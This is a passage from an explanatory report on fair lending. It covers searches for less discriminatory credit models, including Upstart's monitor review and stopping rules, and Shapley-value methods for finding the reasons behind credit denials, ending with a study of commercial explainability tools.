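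Upstart would have earned more from either alternative because it collects a fee for each loan. The expected losses would have fallen on the banks and investors that fund the loans, who might then have invested elsewhere. These loss estimates are uncertain because the monitor assumed that the existing model's predictions were exactly right. That assumption tends to make any model with different predictions look less profitable. In fact, all three models overpredicted default on loans from 2017 and early 2018, and Model 4 did so least.

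The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the same method for future updates.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart and the monitor could not agree on step 2, the performance tolerance, which is how much predictive performance a lender should be willing to lose by switching to a less discriminatory model. Under the official comments on Regulation B at the time, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a method with less disparate impact, and no court had explained what that meant for a scoring model.

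The monitor measured the uncertainty in the existing model's accuracy by dividing past loans into five sets and checking how the model's error varied when each set in turn served as the test. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, which means that a repeat on different loans would land within 10 points about 68% of the time. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it launched the model, so it had little reason to object to an alternative whose average error fell within the same range. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

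Upstart compares two models directly, by testing both on the same loans and asking whether the difference between them could be chance. A simple example, with made-up errors, shows how the two approaches can disagree:

| Test set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Alternative's error | 105 | 125 | 94 | 115 | 136 | 115 |

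The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept any model with an average up to 117, including this alternative. Upstart would reject it because it does worse than the existing model on every set, by four to six points, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.3.

Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some sets of loans are harder to predict than others, but this affects both models, so it does not show which is better. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender has done. With 15 test results instead of five, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points, though it considered that too narrow because the results were not independent. Model 2 would still have passed, but narrowly. It would be strange if a lender could refuse a fairer model simply because it had measured accuracy more carefully.

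However, a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor's strongest point is that a lender picks its existing model because it scores best on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. A lender that insists on equal performance will rarely or never switch, and its search risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach can reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. Upstart also argued that it differs from an ordinary bank because its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible.

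The monitor tried to show that small differences disappear in practice. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because the monitor had used data up to 2021, including the test loans, to choose which features to drop from the alternative.

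Consistency with a lender's own practice seems a better basis for a tolerance than either statistical test. Upstart typically doesn't update its model unless the error falls by at least one point, because a smaller gain would not justify the cost. Upstart would therefore find it hard to claim that a one-point loss is serious. The monitor mentions other lenders that let a model's performance deteriorate by up to 5% before rebuilding it, and that accept the same loss in a fairer alternative. By the standard of consistency, Upstart could still have refused Model 2, whose error was 4.8 points higher.

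The review ended in March 2024 without an agreement, and the monitor admitted that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart had also developed a stronger method for reducing disparities but, citing the cost, planned to use it mainly when the AIR fell below 0.80. It offered to design a programme of lower rates for disadvantaged neighbourhoods, which ECOA permits under certain conditions, but the monitor and the two organisations declined to take part.

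### Lucky candidates

The last step of the search, checking the winning candidate on fresh data, matters because chance usually makes that candidate look fairer than it is. Suppose every candidate has a true approval gap of 10 percentage points, with 80% of white and 70% of Black applicants approved. If the lender tests each one on a different random sample of 2,000 white and 500 Black applicants, the measured gaps will have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The best of 10 candidates will appear to have a gap of about 6.6 points, the best of 100 about 4.4, and the best of 1,000 about 2.8. When the lender tests any of these winners on fresh applicants, the gap will be about 10 points again.

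Larger samples help a lot. If they were ten times as large, the best of 100 candidates would appear to have a gap of about 8.2 points. Testing every candidate on the same applicants also helps, because similar models then have similar sampling errors, but it does not remove the problem. Sampling error also affects measured accuracy, so some candidates will meet the performance tolerance only by chance.

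A lender can avoid this by using one part of its data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test whether that model is fairer and accurate enough. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) credits Auerbach and colleagues with a formal test of this kind, but that test requires the lender to know whether every applicant would have repaid. Lenders lack that information about denied applicants, so they cannot count the benefit of a fairer model approving creditworthy people whom the old model turned down.

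Liu and colleagues work out what a lender can conclude without knowing which denied applicants would have repaid. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by the difference in approval rates. For some lenders, the existing model is inefficient no matter which denied applicants would have repaid. Liu and colleagues show how to build a single alternative for these lenders that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes. For other lenders, whether the existing model is efficient depends on those outcomes. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real loans.

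### Proving that no alternative exists

If a search finds nothing, the lender may simply have looked in the wrong places. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, address this by using exact optimisation instead of sampling. They consider linear models, which add up weighted features and approve everyone above a cutoff, and solve:

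minimise the disparity between groups, subject to limits on the model's error rates

The disparity might be the difference between groups in one type of error. The limits represent the lender's business needs, so a model that meets them counts as good enough. The method either produces a fairer model or proves that none exists in the class of models being searched.

This kind of solver can provide the proof because it keeps the best model found so far and calculates a lower bound on the disparity of any acceptable model in the class. Suppose the lender's current model has a disparity of 12 points. If the solver finds an acceptable model with a disparity of 7 points, the lender has an alternative, even if the solver hasn't yet shown that 7 is the minimum. If the lower bound rises to 12, the lender can stop searching, because no acceptable linear model has a smaller disparity on those data.

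Gillis and colleagues found cases in consumer finance data where ordinary training had produced avoidable disparities. A specific less discriminatory model is much more useful to a plaintiff than an argument that one probably exists. A lender's proof that none exists covers only one set of features, one dataset and one type of model, so a plaintiff could still propose boosted trees. Hays and colleagues note that finding the true optimum is often unrealistic for more complicated models, so they ask a different question.

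### When to stop looking

A lender that retrains its model at random can always train another. Hays and colleagues propose that it stop when the expected improvement from one more model is no longer worth the cost. The lender first estimates the cost of training a model and decides how much it values each percentage point off the gap. If a model costs $50 and a point is worth $1,000, the lender should stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by no more than 0.05 points.

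The lender doesn't know the expected improvement, but it can calculate an upper limit:

limit = best gap so far × p, where p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here t is the number of models trained so far, which must be at least two, and p is an upper limit on the chance that the next one beats the best. The lender chooses δ, the risk it accepts that the limit will fail at some point during the search. Multiplying by the whole gap assumes the extreme case, in which any better model has no gap at all. With δ at 5% and a best gap of 10 points, the limits are:

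| Models trained | Chance that the next is better | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 43.9% | at most 4.4 points |
| 100 | at most 7.4% | at most 0.74 points |
| 1,000 | at most 1.0% | at most 0.10 points |

Before anyone sees the results, the 101st model has only about a 1% chance of being the best so far. The limit is higher because it has to allow for an unlucky run of candidates and hold however many models the lender trains. The lender can therefore check the results as it goes and stop at any point without invalidating the guarantee that, with 95% probability, one more model was not worth its cost when the search stopped.

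The guarantee requires the lender to fix its training procedure in advance and draw each model independently. It also assumes that chance inflates the measured results of later winners at least as much as those of earlier ones. It would not cover the search for Upstart if the optimiser used earlier results to choose later candidates. The guarantee shows only that this procedure is unlikely to find a much better model, not that no fairer model exists. A lender could satisfy the rule quickly with a procedure that produces nearly identical models, so a court would need to examine both the procedure and the certificate.

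In the experiments, a few dozen models were enough. After about 60, each new model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the improvement was tiny after fewer than 10. The rule usually ended the search tens of models later than necessary, and even later on the mortgage data. A more elaborate version, which used the models already trained to estimate the likely size of improvements, did no better.

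This caution can be expensive. In the example with $50 models, if the best gap stayed at 10 points, the rule would have the lender train about 2,100 models. That would cost more than $100,000, although the lender values removing the gap entirely at only $10,000. Hays and colleagues show that the limit halves if the lender can assume that better models are at least as rare as worse ones, but the search would still cost more than $10,000. The rule therefore seems more useful for convincing a court or regulator that a search was long enough than for setting a budget.

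### What lenders do in practice

Most lenders in the interview study by Black and colleagues search much less than this. The researchers approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. These teams typically sort models by risk and fully test only those that most affect customers, such as models for approval and pricing.

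When a test shows a disparity, the most common response is "drop-one" analysis, removing one feature at a time and retraining the model. For a model with 50 features, this produces only 50 alternatives, out of more than a quadrillion possible combinations of features. Removing one feature may achieve little if others carry the same information. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer works. A few interviewees described much larger searches, with thousands of candidates, in which the lender picked the fairest model whose performance was within 1–2% of the best.

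In Coots and colleagues' audit, a correction that barely changed the AUC noticeably shifted approval rates, so even a 1% tolerance may leave a lender many options.

Other lenders accept no loss of predictive performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another described modellers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 against the existing model's 0.50 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well a model separates defaulters from repayers. The same interviewee objected that lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, so they had little basis for calling a similar loss unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. In most firms the fair lending team can only advise, and business executives decide whether to switch models.

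Many interviewees blamed unclear guidance. Regulators expected lenders to search for less discriminatory models, but didn't say how, or how much accuracy to give up. One engineer had never seen two institutions handle the question in exactly the same way, and some interviewees wanted the CFPB to set a number. One lawyer's firm often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it did not know what it would change. But a few firms used the freedom to try more effective methods, which a detailed rule might have prevented.

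If the CFPB had given a specific percentage, lenders' practices would probably have become more uniform. After the agency published its method for estimating race from surnames and addresses, many lenders adopted it. But the same percentage would mean different things depending on how performance is measured, and some lenders use AUC while others use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, simple accuracy or forecast losses in dollars.

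The study did not include small lenders or state regulators, and people may describe their own compliance work generously. Interviewees said regulatory examinations motivated their searches more than the threat of lawsuits did. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so lenders may well be searching less now.

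## Finding the reasons for a denial with Shapley values

A lender that scores applicants with boosted trees can't look up the reasons for a denial in a table of points. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to calculate them. The method compares the declined applicant with an approved one, called the reference, and divides the difference between their scores among the features. The authors worked on model risk at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure.

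### Dividing the gap between two applicants

Suppose Dana's lender now uses boosted trees and picks a reference applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 34% and a loan-to-value ratio of 78%. Dana's ratios are 45% and 92%, and the two applicants are otherwise identical. Dana's predicted log-odds of default are 1.6 higher than the reference applicant's.

To find out how much each ratio contributed, the lender scores two hypothetical applicants. The first has Dana's debt-to-income ratio and the reference's loan-to-value ratio, and scores 0.4 above the reference. The second has Dana's loan-to-value ratio and the reference's debt-to-income ratio, and scores 0.6 above the reference. These effects add up to only 1.0. The remaining 0.6 arises when both ratios are high, so it belongs to neither ratio alone.

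Starting from Dana's application instead has the opposite problem. Lowering only the debt-to-income ratio removes 1.0 and lowering only the loan-to-value ratio removes 1.2, which is more than the whole gap in total. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the lender can switch the features from the reference's values to Dana's:

| Order of switching | Debt-to-income adds | Loan-to-value adds |
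|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income first | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Loan-to-value first | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The two averages add up to exactly 1.6. Each average is the feature's separate effect plus half of the joint effect of 0.6. The main reason for Dana's denial is the loan-to-value ratio.

With three features there are six orders, and with n features there are n! of them. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same features have already switched:

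φₖ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

Here φₖ is the attribution for feature k, S is a set of features other than k, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term f(S) is the model's log-odds for a hybrid applicant who has the declined applicant's values on the features in S and the reference's values on the rest. The sum runs over every S, including the empty set. The fraction in front is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before k.

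The calculation requires a score for each of the 2ⁿ hybrids. For 20 features that is about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable. The calculation needs far fewer scores if the model contains only interactions between pairs of features, because the lender can then handle each pair separately with four scores. Ten features would need 180 scores instead of 1,024.

If the model is additive, the order makes no difference, and the attribution is one subtraction:

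φₖ = gₖ(declined applicant's value) − gₖ(reference's value)

where gₖ is the model's function for feature k. On Dana's old scorecard, this is the difference in points for that feature. Averaging it over everyone who scored at or just above 200 gives the shortfalls in the first comparison, such as 17 points for debt-to-income, or 0.29 in log-odds. So for a scorecard, Shapley values with near-passing references reproduce the first method in the CFPB's commentary, and with all applicants as references they reproduce the second. Nair and colleagues' procedure extends the same comparison to models that have no points to subtract.

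The extension is simplest on the log-odds scale, because even a scorecard has interactions on the probability scale.

### What the axioms guarantee

The formula comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 asked how players in a cooperative game should share what they win together. He proved that only one rule satisfies certain conditions, or axioms. In terms of credit scores, they are:

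- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant and the reference.
- Dummy: a feature that the model does not use gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles in the model, and with the same values, get equal attributions.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The Shapley axioms are useful to lenders. Efficiency means that the values account for the whole gap between the applicant's score and the baseline. The dummy axiom gives a value of zero to features the model doesn't use, which keeps them out of the denial letter. Linearity lets software explain a boosted-tree model one tree at a time and add up the results.

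The proof does not carry over directly to credit models. A player can be absent from a game, but an applicant always has some debt-to-income ratio. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that the axioms concern functions of sets, whereas a model takes numbers as inputs. Someone has to decide what score to give an applicant with a feature "missing", and Shapley's theorem applies only after that decision.

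Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms when features can take any value. One alternative, integrated gradients, moves all the features together in tiny steps from the reference's values to the applicant's and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Suppose a score is the cube of the sum of two features, the reference has zero for both, and the applicant has 5 and 1. The gap between their scores is 216. Nair and colleagues' method divides it into 170 and 46, and integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

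Two more axioms make Nair and colleagues' choice unique. The first is that changing a feature's units, say from dollars to thousands of dollars, must not change its attribution. The second, demand monotonicity, is that if the score can only rise with a feature, raising the applicant's value for that feature must not lower its attribution. A lender with a monotonic model would want this property anyway, since it would be strange if a second late payment reduced the attribution to late payments. Integrated gradients also fail for a practical reason, because they require the score to change smoothly, and scores from boosted trees change in jumps.

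### What replaces a missing value

Versions of the Shapley value differ in what they substitute for the applicant's feature values. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds if the debt-to-income ratio exceeds 43% and uses no other feature. The ratio exceeds 43% for 20% of all applicants and for 40% of those with short credit histories. Dana has a ratio above 43% and a short credit history.

| Version | Values used for missing features | Debt-to-income | Credit history |
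|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Those of one reference with a ratio of 34% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Interventional | Those of applicants drawn at random | 0.8 | 0 |
| Conditional | Those of applicants who match Dana on the features already known | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Nair and colleagues use the baseline version. The interventional version averages the baseline version over many references, who can be all applicants or only approved ones. Learning that someone has a short history raises their expected score from 0.2 to 0.4, so the conditional version attributes part of the denial to Dana's short history, even though the model never used it.

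Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in real data. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional version still gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, while the baseline version gave them zero. They also show that the conditional version can fail when the data is detailed. If nobody else in the data has Dana's exact income, debts or loan amount, any one of these values identifies Dana, and every feature gets the same attribution. An analyst can avoid this by treating similar values as equal, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

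The conditional version therefore seems a poor basis for adverse action notices. Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, so a lender that cited Dana's credit history here would give a false reason. An auditor looking for proxies might still want to know that a feature outside the model predicts its scores.

Lenders also need to check which version their software uses. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods for machine learning, started from the conditional definition but approximates it. Its fast algorithm for trees, TreeSHAP, originally filled in missing features according to how the training data had split at each branch. Sundararajan and Najmi report that its lead author described the implied population as "the distribution generated by the tree". A lender could not describe this population to a customer or a regulator as a group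 of applicants. Later versions of TreeSHAP can compare the applicant with records that the user supplies, which could be those of applicants who narrowly passed.

### From attributions to a letter

Nair and colleagues demonstrate their method on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten features. They fitted a monotonic neural network, set the cutoff at a 25% probability of default, and built a reference from the 75th percentile of every feature. The reference's probability of default was 1.6%. These are the attributions for two declined applicants, after combining related features:

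| Group of features | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Recent inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilization | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total gap | 3.24 | 5.91 |

To turn these Shapley values into reasons, the lender first drops any that are zero or negative. The second applicant's balances lowered the score relative to the reference, so they cannot be a reason for the denial.

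Related features have to be grouped before they are ranked. The late payment group combines three features, whose individual Shapley values are 1.85 for accounts at least 30 days late, 0.98 for accounts at least 60 days late, and 1.71 for the amount past due. The age of the credit history gets 1.57. Without grouping, a letter listing the top four features would give basically the same reason three times.

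Grouping also prevents impossible hybrids. Suppose a declined applicant owes $9,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and the reference owes $2,000 on a card with a $20,000 limit. If the lender switches only utilization, the hybrid owes $2,000 on a $20,000 limit but has a utilization of 90%. No such person can exist, and the model was never trained to score one. If the lender switches balance, limit and utilization together, every hybrid is at least consistent within the group.

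The lender cannot calculate a group's attribution by adding up the attributions of its features. In Nair and colleagues' example, the attributions of the three late payment features sum to 4.55 when calculated separately, but the group's attribution is 4.48. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 0.9 only when an applicant has a 30-day late account, a 60-day late account and high utilization. If the three features are treated separately, each gets 0.3, so the two late payment features get 0.6 in total. If those two are grouped, the penalty is split equally between the group and high utilization, and each gets 0.45. Recording the same problem in more features can therefore increase its share of the penalty. A lender should choose its groups before it sees the results, and base them on what the features measure.

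The lender then ranks the groups and keeps the principal ones. For the first applicant, Nair and colleagues name the age of the credit history and the number of inquiries. Balances account for only 4% of the gap, so the lender does not need to mention them in the letter.

Finally, the lender has to put each group into words. For the first applicant, it could use "limited credit experience" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report" from the CFPB's sample checklist. A group that combines balance, limit and utilization is harder to describe. The lender can't tell from one attribution for all three whether the applicant owes too much or has too low a limit, so it has to look at the underlying figures before it picks a phrase.

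Nair and colleagues argue that a model can support meaningful reasons only if its score changes smoothly, a condition many lenders would find hard to accept. If the score jumps at a debt-to-income ratio of 43%, two nearly identical applicants can get different decisions, and the jump in score is the same size however close their ratios are. This objection applies to boosted trees and to ordinary scorecards with bands. It is a reasonable criticism of the model, but it seems to overstate the problem for the denial notice, because if an applicant lost 15 points for being just over 43%, debt-to-income is a reason for the denial.

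### One applicant with two different main reasons

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, October 2026) shows how much the reasons found for a denial depend on the reference. Sudjianto also co-wrote Nair and colleagues' paper and the work on LDA-XGB1. The study with Burakov uses simulated credit bureau records, so the researchers know every applicant's true risk. They fitted boosted trees and declined the riskiest 20%. They then compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, their log-odds no more than 0.3 below the cutoff. The features form six groups, so each comparison takes only 64 scores.

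They chose the 50 references in two ways. The first draws them at random from everyone who narrowly passed. The second takes those in the same group who are most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sort both people into the same end point.

One declined applicant has an account more than 90 days late and is using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The two policies produce very different comparison groups:

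| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Credit limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
| With any account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% | 100% |
| Accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account | 294 months | 81 months | 181 months |

The attributions differ accordingly:

| Group of features | Against random references | Against similar references |
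|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random references, delinquency is the main reason for the denial. Its attribution of 1.87 exceeds the total gap of 1.76 because other features, such as a clean public record, count in the applicant's favour. Revolving credit contributes nothing to the denial, since the typical random reference uses the same share of available credit as the applicant. When the comparison is with the similar references instead, delinquency explains less of the gap because they all have late payments too. Revolving credit becomes the main reason, since they use only about half as much of their available credit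 as the applicant does.

The second reason under the random policy is the age of the file, which counts against this applicant by 0.40 even though their oldest account is more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that a young file lowers risk when utilization is high, and the attribution correctly reflects this. A lender might then have to tell someone with a 24-year credit history that its length was a reason for the denial, and most applicants would assume the lender had made a mistake.

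Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was the most pronounced. They examined 400 declined applicants in each of five simulated datasets, and switching from one policy to the other changed the main reason for denial in 32% of cases. The most common change was from delinquency to revolving credit, in 11% of cases, while 5% changed from revolving credit to delinquency.

Errors in the model had little effect by comparison. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the fitted model with the true risk and kept the references fixed, the main reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. It also stayed the same for at least 94% when they refitted the model with either of two other popular software libraries. As far as the notices are concerned, choosing the references deserves more of a lender's effort than validating the model.

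The simulation covers only credit bureau features, so it leaves out income and down payment, which also vary among mortgage applicants. The order of Dana's reasons on the old scorecard already depended on the comparison group. The choice of reference is therefore unlikely to matter much less for mortgages, but the 32% is specific to this simulation and these two policies.

### Why the mathematics cannot choose the reference

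Both columns of attributions are correct. Each adds up to its gap and satisfies every axiom, because the axioms only constrain how a lender divides a gap once it has chosen which two scores to compare. The first column explains why this applicant scored worse than people who narrowly passed, and the second explains why the applicant scored worse than those among them who had similar problems.

Sudjianto and Burakov's main proposal, conditional weight of evidence, does not need an approved reference. It measures how much a characteristic changes the odds of default once the lender knows everything else about the applicant. If people with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and learning about someone's revolving credit raises that to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the weight of evidence is ln(2.25) = 0.81. For the applicant in the example, the true values are 2.01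 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both raise the odds of default, and delinquency raises them more.

But this does not settle the main reason either, and Sudjianto and Burakov say it is not meant to. It describes the risk of default in a population, whereas the notice has to explain a score. It also assigns zero evidence to both entries when a credit file records the same late payment in two places, because each entry already reveals what the other does. Averaging over orders fixes that but brings back the fault of the conditional Shapley value. When the researchers removed the direct effect of instalment loans on default, the instalment-loan group's average evidence among declined applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, since instalment debt still signals other problems.

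The choice of references therefore has to be based on the purpose of the notice and on the law. The CFPB's commentary describes its two accepted comparisons in terms of the applicant's score on each factor. Boosted trees do not produce these scores, so a lender that uses them has to rely on the commentary's allowance for other methods with substantially similar results. As Sudjianto and Burakov note, the commentary does not specifically address Shapley values for groups of features. Using random references from just above the cutoff is the closest equivalent of the first accepted comparison. Using references similar to the applicant is harder to defend as giving substantially similar results, because it changed the main reason for a third of applicants.

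A more basic weakness of similar references is that a feature's attribution shrinks when their values for it are close to the applicant's, and vanishes when the values match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest deliberately choosing a reference of the same age as a declined loan applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. That may suit a financial counsellor, but a lender is not allowed to omit a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it. A dishonest lender could use the same technique to keep an embarrassing feature out of its letters, and the attributions would still sum to the correct total.

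A reference can also be too far inside the approval region. Nair and colleagues' first applicant had a risk of 29.4% and missed the 25% cutoff by only 0.22 in log-odds, but the method explained the applicant's full distance from the reference, which was 3.24. More than nine tenths of that gap was the difference between an excellent applicant and a barely acceptable one, which had no bearing on the decision. Nair and colleagues treat this reference as an illustration, and their method works with any other. They also consider using the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant, but warn that the approval boundary is itself an estimate and that a different reference for every applicant would be hard to explain to customers.

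Shanklin and colleagues argued in November 2026 that the reference should be close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, the commentary's first method uses people who narrowly passed, and applicants who want to improve need to know how they fell short of passing. Together, these reasons make a reference near the cutoff the best-supported choice in the procedure. They don't settle which narrow passers to use, but the commentary supports drawing them at random.

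### What it means for a notice to be faithful

Shanklin and colleagues argue more broadly about what lenders and auditors should mean when they call a notice faithful to the model. Requiring the notice to be accurate does not settle this, because a list of reasons can be read as more than one claim about the model's behaviour. For example, "delinquency and inquiries" might mean that the high score depended on these two factors, or that these two would have been enough to produce it.

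Their example of an application with four problems shows the difference. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds, but only together, while delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Take two possible notices with two reasons each. One test gives the named factors the reference's values and checks how far the log-odds fall. Another keeps the named factors, gives everything else the reference's values, and checks how much of the excess over the reference remains. A better notice should do better on both:

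| Reasons named | Fall without the named factors | Excess left with only the named factors |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and credit history | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The first test, known as comprehensiveness, favours the second notice, because removing the short history also removes the joint effect. The second test, known as sufficiency, favours the first notice, because a short history has no effect on its own. Both tests are published and neither contains an error, but an auditor who used only one would reach a firm conclusion that a colleague using the other would reject.

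Shanklin and colleagues examined eight tests of faithfulness and found that they differ in which altered applications they score, how the score should respond, and how they combine the results. The requirement to be accurate does not settle any of these choices. They conclude that there is no point in looking for one correct test, and that a lender should justify each choice by the form of the notice, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

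They then apply this to Nair and colleagues' method, which contains its own implicit test. The test is to replace random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, with groups weighted suitably by size. For a fixed number of reasons, a notice listing the factors with the largest Shapley values best tracks the results, in that the score tends to fall more when the replaced group contains more of the listed factors. A lender that ranks reasons by Shapley value has therefore chosen a definition of faithfulness, intentionally or not.

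It is less clear whether that definition suits these notices than which reference to use. Dividing joint effects has the advantage of not counting the same effect in full for several factors. But the notice lists reasons without amounts, so the applicant never sees the division, and the commentary does not define principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares. The Shapley ranking can also omit the factor whose correction would help most, as it does in the example. However, ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two problems can trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the Shapley definition suits these notices.

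In practice, the conflict arises only when an applicant has more serious problems than the letter has room for. In the example, a letter with four reasons would include all of them. A lender could also calculate the effect of correcting each factor alone, which takes one extra score per factor, and review any letter that omits a factor with a larger effect than those it lists.

### Other objections

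Critics also often object that hybrid applicants are unrealistic even with sensible groups. A hybrid might combine Dana's short credit history with a reference's eight credit cards, and boosted trees may give strange scores to combinations absent from the training data. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the model's typical error on hybrids was 0.24 to 0.27 in log-odds, about the same as its error of 0.23 to 0.30 on real declined applicants. This is reassuring, but their groups were only moderately related and they had 100,000 training records. A lender with less data should check how many of its hybrids resemble real applicants in its data.

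*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and proposes using knowledge of cause and effect. If someone lost their job and then missed payments, an analyst might want to switch employment first in every order, so that any effect the two share is attributed to employment. This makes sense for a researcher who wants to know why people default, but it fits a denial notice less well, because the lender has to report what its model scored and would need a causal theory of each applicant's finances to decide the order.

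The last objection is that the software often gives different answers on different runs. With many features, it scores only a sample of the hybrids and compares the applicant with only a sample of the references. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studies this variation on datasets including two on consumer credit. One of those two has 16 features, which give 65,536 possible hybrids for each reference, but the study's limit was 1,024. That limit was enough to cover every hybrid when there were ten features or fewer.

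Reasons with nearly equal shortfalls are the most likely to change order between runs. Suppose the points for each feature on Dana's scorecard have a standard deviation of 10 among people who narrowly passed. The average of 50 references then has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is more than the one-point difference between Dana's shortfalls on credit history and late payments. Their order could easily differ between two runs, and a letter with room for only two reasons might then list different ones. With half a dozen groups, a lender can prevent this with little computation by scoring every hybrid against every narrow passer in its records and saving the list of references, so that it gets the same reasons each time.

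## A test of commercial explanation and fairness tools

Many lenders buy software to find the reasons for denials and to look for fairer models. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested such software from seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of these tools. Both were professors at Stanford's business school at the time, and Blattner also co-wrote the study of thin credit files with Nelson.

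They ran the study with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that researches financial technology. FinRegLab (2022) released the first version in April 2022, and the 2023 report updates it. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment fund Flourish Ventures funded the study. The report does not identify which company produced which result, so it can help a lender choose a method but not a product.

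### The applicants and the models

The data came from a national credit bureau and covered more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Blattner and Spiess used half the data to train models and half to test them. They counted an applicant as defaulting if, within two years, the applicant fell seriously behind on any card, had a card debt written off or went bankrupt. About 15% of those with a known outcome defaulted.

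The researchers built two simple models and two complex ones, and gave all four to the companies. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) compares Black and Hispanic applicants with white applicants, using race and ethnicity estimated from names and addresses.

| Model | Features | AUC | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 |
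| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 |

The complex models look more accurate, but their higher AIR probably has more to do with the cutoffs than with fairer scores, since the standardized mean difference is almost the same for all four models, between 0.55 and 0.57. At each cutoff, approved applicants had an average predicted default rate of 5%. A more accurate model can usually approve more people within that limit, and the AIR tends to rise with the approval rate.

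### Whether the tools named the right features

For the main explanation test, the researchers picked 3,000 applicants for whom the boosted trees predicted a default risk above 10%, and treated them as denied. They asked for the four features that contributed most to each denial. Five companies answered, and the researchers added four open-source versions, making nine sets of answers.

Six of the nine used Shapley values. The other three used LIME, which scores many altered copies of an application and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients show which features mattered.

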